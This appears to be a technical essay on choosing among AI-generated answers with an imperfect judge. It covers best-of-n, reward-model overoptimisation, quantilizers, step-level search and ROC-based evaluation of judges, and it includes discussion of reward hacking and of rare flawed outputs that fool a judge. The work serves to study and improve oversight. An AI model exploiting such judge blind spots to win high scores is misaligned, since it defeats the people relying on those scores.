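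Her picks still get better as the pool grows. At every pool size, she gets 45% of the gain a perfect judge would get from the same plans. Because her judgement is poor, she needs nearly 60 plans to do as well as a perfect judge does with four. Premise 3, that the judge's ability survives selection for high scores, holds here for every n. So a winning score that is mostly error is not evidence that selection does harm.

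### Heavy tails

The result changes if very large errors are more common than the normal distribution allows. Keep the true values normal, let the errors follow any independent distribution, and write f(s) for the density of scores at s. The expected true value of a candidate with score s is then

−d/ds log f(s),

which is the proportional rate at which candidates thin out as the score rises. If they thin out quickly near s, very large errors must be rare, and a candidate needs some true value to get that far. If they thin out slowly, a large error is explanation enough.

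With normal errors, candidates thin out faster and faster as the score rises, so expected true value keeps rising too. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, with the same standard deviation of 2, the rate levels off at 0.71, and the expected true value of the officer's pick never exceeds 0.71, however many plans she reads. With power-law errors, the rate falls back towards zero. If the chance of an error larger than x shrinks like 1/x³, a plan with a very high score s has an expected true value of about 4/s, so a plan with an extremely high score is expected to be hardly better than one with an average score.

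The table compares normal errors with power-law errors of the same standard deviation (a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Plans to choose from | True value of the pick, normal errors | True value of the pick, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1.72 | 0.14 |

With power-law errors, the officer does best when she chooses from about 20 plans. With more plans, the winning score rises quickly, but the quality of the winning plan falls toward average. She loses the benefit of judging, but her pick never becomes worse than a random plan, because a plan with an enormous error is still an average plan.

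The row for two plans shows that testing judges on pairs can mislead. The judge with power-law errors does better on pairs because most of her errors are smaller, and her average squared error is the same as the other judge's. Neither test would reveal that she is much worse at choosing among a thousand plans.

### One bad plan in a thousand

A judge who gives marks out of ten can't make power-law errors, because her scale has a maximum. She can still fail badly if some rare kind of bad plan always gets full marks. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is of this kind. The officer submits such a plan whenever her pool contains one. The probability that it does is 1% with 10 plans, 10% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000.

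Unlike the independent errors above, this can make selection much worse than not selecting. Suppose a bad plan has a true value of −10 and her errors on all other plans are normal, as before. The expected value of her pick then peaks at about 0.62 with around 20 plans, and falls to 0.06 with 100 plans and −5.8 with 1,000.

She would probably not find out from an ordinary test. A specialist who audits 100 randomly chosen plans has a 90% chance of seeing no bad plans, and the officer's accuracy on the other plans doesn't change.

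Stuart Armstrong described an early version of this worry in *Siren Worlds and the Perils of Over-Optimised Search* (2014). He imagined people searching through possible futures for the one that looks best by criteria they can check. Among enough futures there may be a "siren world", which is perfect by those criteria but terrible in ways they don't cover, and a thorough search would select it over a merely good future. A brief search would probably never find it, so in Armstrong's argument, as in the officer's case, a flawed standard becomes dangerous when the search is thorough.

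### Measuring selection pressure

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, can overstate the selection pressure. It is an upper bound when the generator can write the same output twice, though Gao and colleagues treat it as exact. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, because selection can at most submit the same answer every time. The formula, however, grows without limit as n rises. It is close for long texts, which almost never repeat word for word.

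A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee safety. With the power-law judge, an optimiser could replace 1% of the generator's outputs with ones that score above 10,000. This would raise the average score by about 100 and leave average true value almost unchanged. The divergence would be only about 0.2 nats, roughly the same as from picking the better of two candidates. Khalaf and colleagues credit *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) with demonstrating this danger for reinforcement learning. According to the paper's title, a KL penalty does not prevent it.

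Best-of-n can't concentrate optimization pressure in that way, because it makes any output at most n times as likely as it was under the generator. The remedies below all depend on such a cap or on extra information about the judge's errors.

### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

The best-known measurements of how true quality responds to selection pressure come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human verdicts were too expensive for the number of comparisons they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as ground truth and called its scores *gold*. The judges were smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on the larger model's preferences between pairs of answers. The generator was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters.

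Averaged over many prompts, gold scores first rose and then fell as the judge had more answers to choose from. For best-of-n the researchers fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants for each judge. The improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and it is back to zero at twice that d. They chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the new results well.

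Suppose, for illustration, that α and β put the peak at 4 nats, which is about 147 samples. Sixteen samples would then give 90% of the greatest possible improvement, 1,000 would give 95%, and 60,000 would give 66%. The curve is this flat because pressure grows so slowly with n, so an operator loses little by stopping at 16 samples or by somewhat overshooting the best n.

Results vary between prompts much more than the averages show. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the judge's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 answers, it preferred one about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it chose one about potholes, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. An operator could not have determined the best n from this question alone.

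Larger judges and more training data both improved gold scores after selection. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, whatever their size. The generator's size had little effect on where gold scores peaked.

Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, since under such errors true value always rises with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in all its training examples, a reward model might give its highest scores to answers that are far too long. They associate β with these errors, and β was smaller for larger judges, which fits their explanation. Ordinary noise instead reduces α, making the initial climb less steep.

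The same experiments showed that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and far more before the gold score began to fall. A model can drift far from its starting point in directions that affect neither the judge's score nor true quality. When the researchers plotted gold scores against the judge's scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

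The experiment measures only how far a judge departs from the model that trained it. If people make systematic mistakes when they compare answers, those mistakes would cause further losses. The generators were also too weak to exploit the judge on purpose, so Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating the curve to models that could.

### When further selection must do harm

The experiments leave open whether quality has to fall eventually. Let u be a candidate's percentile in the judge's scores, from 0 to 1, and let r(u) be the average true value of candidates at that percentile. In best-of-n the winner's percentile has the density n·u^(n − 1), so the expected true value of the pick is

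Q(n) = ∫ r(u) · n·u^(n − 1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

Best-of-n depends on the judge only through the function r. When each candidate is either right or wrong, r follows from the judge's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

In a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", Khalaf and colleagues state that curves like Q either move in one direction throughout or turn exactly once. This is weaker than the title suggests, since quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

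The theorem is also too strong as stated, because it covers any true value that is bounded and never negative. Suppose plans between the judge's 90th and 99th percentiles are worth 1, plans in the top 0.01% are also worth 1, and all others are worth 0. With 25 plans, the expected value of the pick is 0.71. With 500, it falls to 0.06, because the winner now usually comes from between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, where plans are worth 0. With 50,000, it rises again to 0.99, so the curve has turned twice.

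The claim does hold if r changes direction at most once, which is a reasonable assumption about many judges. As n grows, the winner's percentile approaches 1, so Q comes to depend only on the highest-scoring candidates. If true value rises with the score up to some point and then falls from there to the top, a large enough n must make the pick worse. If true value rises all the way, as it does with normal errors, more samples always help. To tell which case applies, an operator needs ground truth on the candidates that the judge scores highest, and a random sample contains few of them.

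### Choosing n with the help of ground truth

If some ground truth is available, the operator can look for the peak and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues automate this in an algorithm called HedgeTune. It takes a set of answers with both the judge's scores and true scores, estimates r, and solves for the n at which the slope of Q is zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · u^(n − 1) du = 0.

If r changes direction more than once there may be several solutions, and some of them may be low points instead of peaks.

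HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n that select less strongly for high scores. In one, *soft best-of-n*, the operator draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ = 0, the judge has no influence, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A lower λ therefore lets the operator draw many candidates without favoring high scores as strongly as best-of-n does.

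*Best-of-Poisson* has a single setting, μ. The operator draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. This comes very close to the best possible trade-off between the judge's average score and KL divergence. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average score. This is useful because the theoretical optimum is impractical to sample from directly. But raising the judge's score efficiently doesn't protect against errors in that score.

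In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a judge that was accurate except on its top-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower true value. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. They also trained small judges on preferences from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. Some judges' scores conflicted with the larger model's throughout, and the best setting for those judges was to ignore their scores.

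The foundation could tune n on a batch of old plans that specialists have assessed, if new plans resemble them. But the best n depends on the rarest and highest-scoring candidates, so the batch must be large. A flaw that affects one plan in 1,000 will usually be missing from a batch of 200, and the tuned n will then be too high.

### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the generator's outputs, such as the top 5%, rather than submitting the highest-scoring one. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrive at effectively the same rule from a different starting point. They draw N candidates, keep the N/M with the highest scores, and submit one of those at random, so 1/M corresponds to q.

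The rule makes no output more than 1/q times as likely as the generator made it. The selected outputs therefore cause, on average, at most 1/q times as much harm as the generator's outputs. This limit holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, and it doesn't weaken as the pool grows.

In the example with one bad plan in 1,000, an officer who picks at random from her top 5% submits a bad plan 2% of the time, whether she has read 1,000 plans or a million. With ordinary best-of-n, she would have to stop at about 20 plans to keep the risk that low. The expected true value of an ordinary plan from her top 5% is 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the best of 20. So she gets a better plan for the same risk, but she has to read many more plans.

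This method's weakness is that its guarantee is relative to the generator. If 5% of the generator's plans are bad and the officer gives all of them full marks, her top 5% will all be bad. Someone also has to choose q, and the right value depends on how common the bad plans are.

### Pessimism about high scores

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how well any selection method can do when we know only the judge's average squared error, ε², on typical outputs of the generator. A method's *regret* is how far its expected true value falls short of an ideal selector's. A number C measures how far the ideal selector's choices differ from what the generator usually writes. If each candidate is either right or wrong and the ideal selector always submits a right one, C is one divided by the solve rate, or about 33 for the officer's lemma.

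There is a proof that no method can guarantee a regret below ¼·√(C·ε²), where ε is the judge's typical error and C depends on the generator. If the judge's scores run from 0 to 1 and are typically off by 0.1, this bound is 0.14 for C = 33. A better selection rule can't lower the bound, but a better judge or generator can.

For best-of-n they prove an upper bound on regret that, leaving out constants and logarithms, has the form

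C/N + √(N·ε²).

As N grows, the first term shrinks, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something excellent, but the second term grows. Best-of-n can make an output up to N times as likely, so it can also multiply the judge's average squared error by up to N. This happens when all of her error comes from a rare class of outputs that she greatly overrates, as with the bad plans above.

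An operator who balances the two terms gets a regret proportional to ε^(2/3), while the theoretical limit is proportional to ε. If the judge's typical error falls to a tenth of its value, the limit also falls to a tenth, but the guarantee for best-of-n falls only to about a fifth. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases best-of-n actually does this badly, even with the best choice of N.

In their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, the operator first draws N candidates and uses their scores to compute a cutoff λ. She then draws new candidates one at a time and accepts each with a probability that is zero below the cutoff and rises in proportion to how far the score exceeds it. She submits the first one she accepts. A setting β controls how steeply the probability rises and limits how much more likely any output can become. With the right β, the method matches the theoretical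 limit up to a constant factor. For any fixed β, its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

In one of their experiments, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell, while accuracy with the pessimistic method stayed level. But the best β depends on C and ε, which an overseer seldom knows. The later papers also give a less favorable account of the method's practical results. Sriraman and Block note that well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the pessimistic method in the original experiments, or matched it with fewer samples.

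### Why another analysis finds best-of-n optimal

Sriraman and Block reach a much more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. They prove that with a well-chosen n it is as good as any selection method can be, up to a logarithmic factor. The two papers share an author, Adam Block, and their theorems don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

Huang and colleagues measure success by expected true value. Sriraman and Block measure it by *win rate*, the probability that the pick is better than a random output of the generator, with ties counting half. They also measure the judge's error differently, as the share of pairs of typical outputs ranked wrongly. They argue that this suits practice better, because most reward models learn from pairwise comparisons and nobody observes a numerical true value.

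The decisive assumption is that the size of a mistake doesn't matter. In the cases where Huang and colleagues find that best-of-n does badly, the judge's score is very far from the true value on rare outputs. Their rarity means they hardly affect the win rate, which counts a disastrous plan as one lost comparison, just like a plan slightly worse than average. Win rate is a sensible measure for an assistant that writes birthday speeches, but for the officer's plans it leaves out how much harm the remaining mistakes do, which is the subject of premise 4.

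When every candidate is either right or wrong, all mistakes are the same size and the two measures agree. Both papers find that tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that case. An overseer therefore gains little from a more elaborate selection rule when choosing among proofs, but may gain a lot when choosing among plans.

Even when measured by win rate, best-of-N fails if N is too large. The judge-error term in Sriraman and Block's bound is proportional to N times the share of pairs that the judge ranks wrongly. If the judge gets 1% of pairs wrong, the bound gives no guarantee by the time N reaches 100. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top 1/M of samples, replaces N with M in this term, so the operator can add samples without weakening the guarantee.

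### Marking down unfamiliar answers

A cap on pressure applies equally to all of the judge's high scores, whether or not they are reliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify which scores to distrust. Their method, *caution*, assumes that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it usually scores.

The operator trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using typical answers from the generator. No one has to label these answers as right or wrong. The network predicts less accurately for unfamiliar answers, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. The operator subtracts a multiple of that error from the judge's score and submits the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

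The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, as the generator. The researchers trained the small network only on problems from GSM8K, then tested the method on GSM8K and two harder sets, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct picks at the best pool size and at the largest, 512 candidates.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
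|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Score minus strangeness | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Least strangeness, ignoring the score | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the damage from overoptimisation. It raised accuracy at 512 candidates by nearly ten percentage points and improved on the best result that the judge achieved alone at any pool size. On BigBench-Hard, where accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, the answers that the judge scored highest were nearly always wrong.

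The last row makes it harder to read the result as support for weak judges. On both of the harder sets, the operator would have done best to ignore the judge and submit the most familiar-looking answer. Selecting among the answers did help on those sets, but using the judge's scores made the selection worse.

Some of the penalty's benefit may also come from formatting. Yu and colleagues describe a long, wrong answer that the judge ranked first out of 1,000 and that fell to 996th after the penalty. It lacked the required final line with the numerical answer, which they suggest led the small network to flag it as unusual. A penalty for ignoring the format is useful on a benchmark, but it would not catch a subtle error in a properly formatted proof.

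The proof that caution improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified case in which true value is a linear function of the output. How well the method works for oversight depends on whether good answers look familiar. If the correct proof of the officer's lemma uses an idea that the generator produces once in a hundred attempts, the method penalizes that proof for being unusual, just as it penalizes a strange mistake.

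## Search that is judged step by step

In best-of-n and the methods derived from it, the generator finishes every candidate before the judge sees any. In step-level search, the judge scores unfinished outputs and the generator continues only those that score well. This can save a lot of work, because the generator doesn't have to finish a proof whose second line is wrong. But if the judge accepts a wrong line, the generator builds the rest of the proof on that mistake.

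The simplest version is *beam search*. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, describe it with two numbers, K and b. The generator writes K possible first steps. The judge keeps the best b, and the generator continues each of them in K/b ways, which makes K candidates again. This repeats until all b outputs are finished. If K = 8 and b = 2, the foundation officer reads eight opening lines, keeps two, then reads four continuations of each. If b equals K, she discards nothing until the end, which is ordinary best-of-n.

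Researchers call a model that scores steps a process reward model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) distinguishes judges that look for errors in the latest step from judges that estimate whether the generator can still complete the partial answer correctly. The second task is probably harder for a weak judge. The officer may be able to see that a line follows from the previous one without knowing whether the approach will work.

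### What the officer gains by judging steps

Suppose each proof of the officer's lemma has 30 steps and every step is equally hard. A solve rate of 3% then means the generator gets each step right about 89% of the time. If the officer never misjudged a step, she could assemble a correct proof from about 34 candidate steps. If she sampled whole proofs instead, she would need 33 of them, or about 1,000 steps.

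Step-by-step search can also help her if she makes mistakes. Suppose she accepts 88% of correct steps and 20% of wrong ones, the same rates used earlier for whole proofs. By the precision formula, a step she accepts is correct 97% of the time, and all 30 are correct 43% of the time. When she judged whole proofs at those rates, only 12% of her picks were correct. She could also reach 43% by rejecting every finished proof that contains a step she doubts, but she would need about 670 proofs to find one in which she accepted every step, whereas with step-level search she reads about 37 steps.

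These figures assume that her mistakes on different steps are independent and that she judges a step as well as she judges a whole proof.

### Exposure over thirty steps

Suppose 1% of the steps the generator writes contain an error that the officer doesn't notice. If she sees one candidate per step, a 30-step proof contains at least one such error with probability 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%.

Suppose she chooses from eight candidates at each step and always picks one with an error she hasn't noticed, if there is one, perhaps because a step that skips a difficulty reads better than one that deals with it. She then goes wrong at any given step with probability 1 − 0.99^8, or 7.7%, and somewhere in the proof with probability 1 − 0.99^240, or 91%.

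Both figures assume that unnoticed errors occur independently across steps and candidates. If all eight candidates tend to share the same error, the second figure is too high. It is also a worst case, because if unnoticed errors look no better than correct steps and the officer picks at random among the candidates she accepts, her risk over the whole proof goes back to about 26%. If correct steps usually look better, her risk is lower still.

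Eight whole proofs also contain 240 steps, so best-of-8 has the same worst case of 91%. But a winning whole proof usually contains one unnoticed error, while the proof she assembles step by step contains 2.3 on average, because she can collect errors from different candidates.

More generally, step-level search applies far more selection pressure for the same amount of writing. Picking the best of eight candidates applies 1.2 nats, so doing it at each of 30 steps applies 36 nats, about as much as picking the best of 10^16 whole proofs. Best-of-8 on whole proofs can make an output at most eight times as likely, while step-level selection can make one up to 8^30, or about 10^27, times as likely. The limit on n still gives the officer some protection against a disastrous flaw that fits inside a single step, since she sees only 240 candidate steps, but not against a flaw spread over the whole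 output.

### Beam search against plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with plain sampling on two sets of mathematics problems, using generators and judges with seven billion parameters. They measured coverage among the finished solutions. On the easier set, GSM8K, beam search with a process reward model as the judge was more than 20 percentage points ahead when each method produced one solution. With 32 solutions each, it was about 5 points behind. On the harder set, MATH, it ended nearly 30 points behind, although it generated eight candidates for every step it kept.

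Beam search did worst on the hardest MATH problems, where an overseer would most want help. Using one of the process reward models, it led by 2.5 points on these problems with one solution but trailed by 37.8 points with 32. On the easiest problems, it trailed by 11.6 points.

The researchers traced most failures of beam search to the judge. With a judge that estimates the chance of success, 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and problem set, included a step where the generator produced viable partial solutions and the judge discarded them all. The researchers counted a partial solution as viable if any of a few attempted completions reached the right answer, so some of the discarded ones may have contained errors and succeeded by luck.

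Coverage overstates how well plain sampling works, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. But *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares step-level search with best-of-n on final-answer accuracy, and finds that step-level search is no better even though it uses more compute. The judge's scores also became less reliable as the search went deeper.

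*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) explains the failures as a form of overoptimisation. At each step the judge compares many partial solutions, and she may overrate a dead end so much that it outscores every viable candidate. If she keeps only the top candidate, one such error ruins the search. Keeping the top b candidates (a wider beam) reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because b dead ends can still outscore every viable candidate at the same step. The proof assumes that the judge's errors are normally distributed, independent between candidates, and smaller as the solution nears its end. This last assumption fits poorly with the finding that judges get less reliable with depth.

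Their remedy is to keep partial solutions that score highly and differ from one another. This improved step-level search by 17% to 35% on average, without changing the judge.

### Small errors and backtracking

Beam search never returns to a candidate it has discarded. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, ask whether a search that can undo its choices works better with a flawed judge. Their judge estimates the probability that the generator would complete a partial output acceptably. They aim to produce acceptable outputs in the same proportions as the generator does. Rejection sampling with a perfect judge would achieve this too, but with much more computation.

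The obvious method picks each next step with probability proportional to the generator's own probability times the judge's estimate. This works perfectly if the estimates are exact, but small errors in them can build up. In one of the paper's examples, the generator writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The judge's only error is that it slightly overrates strings ending in *a*. If it overrates them by 10%, the method picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, that adds 24 extra *a*'s on average, about one and a half standard deviations. The error distorts the mix of outputs, but every string is still acceptable.

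In a second example, which is closer to the officer's situation, the judge is always one step late and gives each partial output the score that the one before it deserved. All possible next steps then get the same score, so the search does no better than it would without a judge. A layperson might well judge proofs this way, noticing a mistake only when the next line looks absurd.

The researchers' algorithm, VGB, lets the search use such late information. At each move it either adds a step or erases the last one. The weight on erasing is the judge's score for the current partial output, and the weight on each possible next step is the generator's probability for that step times the judge's score for the result. Suppose the current output scores 0.4. If its continuations also average 0.4, the algorithm erases half the time. If they average only 0.1, the last step was probably worse than it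 looked, and the algorithm erases 80% of the time. (It also stays where it is on half of all moves, which the proof needs.)

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB produces outputs in almost exactly the right proportions if the judge's score for every partial output is within a constant factor of the truth and the check on finished outputs is exact. Errors in the partial scores then slow the search without affecting those proportions. The search time grows with the cube of the output's length, or with its square in an improved version, whereas plain sampling can take exponentially long.

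The officer can't check a finished proof exactly, so this guarantee doesn't cover her. It suits tasks such as formal proof, where the result is hard to find but software can check it. The paper also gives a guarantee that doesn't need the exact check, but requires the judge's scores to be accurate on average over the outputs that the search is aiming for. This guarantee is weaker, because it ensures only that most good outputs keep some fraction of their proper probability. With 30 steps and scores off by a factor of two on average, it ensures that nine-tenths of the good outputs keep at least about 1/58,000 of their proper probability. The actual fraction may be much higher, but somebody would still have to pick out the good outputs.

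In the experiments, VGB generally matched the intended mix of outputs better than the simple method, but it used more computation. The tasks were small, such as balancing brackets and writing sentences without the letter e, and none involved a judge overseeing a more capable generator.

Beam search can miss the best result even when the judge's estimates are perfect. Suppose one opening leads to an excellent result once in 1,024 attempts and otherwise to nothing, while another always leads to a poor result worth 1/512 as much. The second opening has twice the average value. In a 20-step version of the paper's example, beam search discards every candidate with the first opening unless it keeps more than 512 candidates at a time. Sampling in proportion to value reaches the excellent result a third of the time.

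### A theorem in favour of step judges

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove that a learned step judge can turn a weak generator into a reliable one. They assume that after any correct partial answer, the generator has at least some probability α of writing a correct next step. If α is 10% and an answer has 30 steps, the generator alone might be entirely right only once in 10^30 attempts. With the judge, it proposes versions of each step until the judge accepts one, then moves to the next step. If the judge rejects about 80 proposals in a row, the system answers "I don't know". With that limit, the generator would run out of proposals before producing a correct step on at most 1% of problems.

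The probability of a wrong answer is then at most the probability that the judge accepts any wrong step during the search. The theorem is consistent with the 26% and 91% above because its bound covers the judge's errors over the whole search. In this example the judge evaluates about 270 wrong steps per answer, so to keep wrong answers below 1%, it can accept only about one wrong step in 27,000.

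The officer's lemma is less demanding because the generator is better. If she accepts every correct step, she sees an average of 3.7 wrong steps per proof and can reach 99% precision by accepting at most one wrong step in 370. If she judged whole proofs instead, she would see an average of 32 wrong proofs before a correct one and could accept at most one in 3,200 for the same precision. Dividing the proof into 300 steps would only lower the average number of wrong steps to 3.5, so smaller steps help her if they make each error easier to see.

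The theorem never requires the judge to be able to write the steps, so a judge weaker than the generator could in principle satisfy it. It does make four other demands:

- Somebody must be able to tell whether a step is correct from the problem and the steps before it.
- The kind of judge being trained must be capable of making this decision perfectly.
- During training, an expert who is never wrong must label the steps.
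- The expert must also reject valid steps that lead nowhere, since otherwise a correct partial answer might have no correct continuation.

A weak judge can meet the first two when the steps are small and follow explicit rules, but the third is harder. If the foundation has a specialist to label the steps, the officer's software can learn from those labels and then work without the specialist. If the officer has to label the steps herself, the theorem doesn't apply when she makes mistakes, and Balcan and colleagues list noisy human labels as an open problem. She would also have trouble judging progress. In a proof, misjudging progress is fairly harmless as long as she can check that the last line states the lemma, because a search that goes off course ends in "I don't know" instead of a wrong proof.

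The judge must also train on the partial answers that result from its own decisions. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which a judge wrongly rejects a good step, and the generator then produces a bad step that never appears with a perfect judge. A judge trained only on a perfect judge's sessions would have no example of that step. Rohatgi and colleagues find a related problem: even excellent accuracy on the generator's ordinary outputs provides no guarantee for the search, because the search leads to partial outputs that the generator rarely produces by itself.

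### Errors that no single step contains

The theorem's first condition fails when every step is acceptable but the whole is not. For example, a proof may use a word in one sense in line 4 and another in line 22, or a program may consist of functions that are each sound but together leak a password.

Step-level search can make such flaws much more common. Suppose the officer is choosing a research plan with 30 stages, and the cost of each stage varies independently with a standard deviation of $10,000. Costly stages look more thorough, so she always prefers the most expensive option. If she picks one of eight whole plans, she overspends by $78,000 on average. If she picks one of eight options at each stage, she overspends by $427,000 on average, although a typical chosen stage costs only $14,000 more than average. A judge who looked at each stage separately would find nothing wrong, but anyone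 who added up the budget would notice the excess at once.

A weak judge does better judging steps when a wrong step is easier to recognise than a wrong output, as in a detailed proof or a long calculation. When the errors lie in how the parts fit together, as they often do in plans and designs, she should compare a modest number of finished outputs. Where both kinds of error matter, she can use step scores to guide the search and then judge the result as a whole, provided she is willing to reject it. Some evidence supports giving the finished output more weight. Of the step-level methods that *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* compares, the one with the best average rank used only the scores of finished solutions.

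## How to tell whether a judge is good enough to select

An operator who plans to rely on a judge, for whole outputs or single steps, should test the judge first. The usual test compares the judge's scores with ground truth over a large, mixed collection of outputs and reports an average, such as a correlation. A judge can do well on this test and still be nearly useless for selection, because the average is a poor measure of how well the judge compares candidates for the same task. It is also a poor measure of how accurate the judge's highest scores are, and selection from a large pool depends almost entirely on the few candidates that receive them.

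### Agreement across tasks and within a task

Suppose the foundation has an easy lemma, for which 90% of the generator's proofs are correct, and a hard one, for which 10% are. The officer can tell only which lemma is harder, so she gives every proof of the easy lemma 8 out of 10 and every proof of the hard one 3. Over equal numbers of both, her scores correlate at 0.8 with correctness, which most people would call excellent. But all her scores for the same lemma tie, so the proof she picks for it is no better than a random one.

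Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this problem in a strong language model. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but at only 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, and knowing that a prompt tends to get poor responses doesn't help anyone choose among them. GPT-5's *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge achieves, was 21%.

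Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison doesn't reliably help. With four responses per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26% when it scored them separately and 12% when it compared every pair.

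A judge's overall correlation with the reference scores can also easily rise without its picks improving. Calibration, which rescales a judge's scores to match the reference scores better, raised the correlation by about 23% on average across five judges. It hardly changed recovery, because rescaling keeps the candidates in the same order. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four responses apart.

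The responses in the main experiment came from several models and system prompts, whereas best-of-n draws them all from one generator. Landesberg also tested responses from a single generator, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and found an overall correlation of 0.70 but recovery of only 2.2%. That test used just 24 prompts, so the exact recovery figure means little. In all these experiments on open-ended prompts, the reference scores are also only a proxy for quality.

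### The ROC curve

Any judge who gives scores can accept or reject once the operator sets a threshold. If the threshold is very high, she accepts almost nothing, and her true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f are both near zero. As the operator lowers it, both rates rise, reaching 1 when she accepts everything. The *ROC curve* plots t against f over all thresholds, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If a judge guesses, her curve is the diagonal between these points, and a better judge's curve bows above it.

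*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the *area under the curve*, or AUC, as the probability that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A judge that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1. When AUC is used to assess selection, the two candidates must come from the same task. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that a judge of software patches had an AUC of 0.79 when he pooled all the tasks and 0.75 within tasks, so pooling doesn't always mislead badly.

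Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that when answers are either right or wrong, the accuracy of selection on a task depends only on the generator's solve rate p and the judge's ROC curve for that task. With two candidates, both are correct with probability p². One is correct and the other wrong with probability 2p(1 − p), and the judge then picks the correct one with probability AUC. So for best-of-2,

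accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC.

With more candidates, AUC is no longer enough. Let T(x) be the true-positive rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate is x. Then

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) · n · ∫ [(1 − p)(1 − x) + p(1 − T(x))]^(n − 1) dx, taken from 0 to 1.

The expression in square brackets is the share of candidates that score below the threshold. Raised to the power n − 1, it is the probability that all the other candidates score lower than a wrong one at that threshold, and the integral averages this probability over wrong candidates. When n is large, the power is close to zero unless x is close to zero, so best-of-n depends only on the left end of the curve, where the highest scores are.

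### Two judges with the same AUC

Two judges select answers on a task with a solve rate of 20%. Judge A's ROC curve is T = √x. Judge B's runs in straight lines from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.583) to (1, 1). Both have an AUC of 0.667, so each selects a correct answer from two candidates 25.3% of the time.

| Candidates | Judge A's accuracy | Judge B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 25.3% | 25.3% |
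| 4 | 32.5% | 31.5% |
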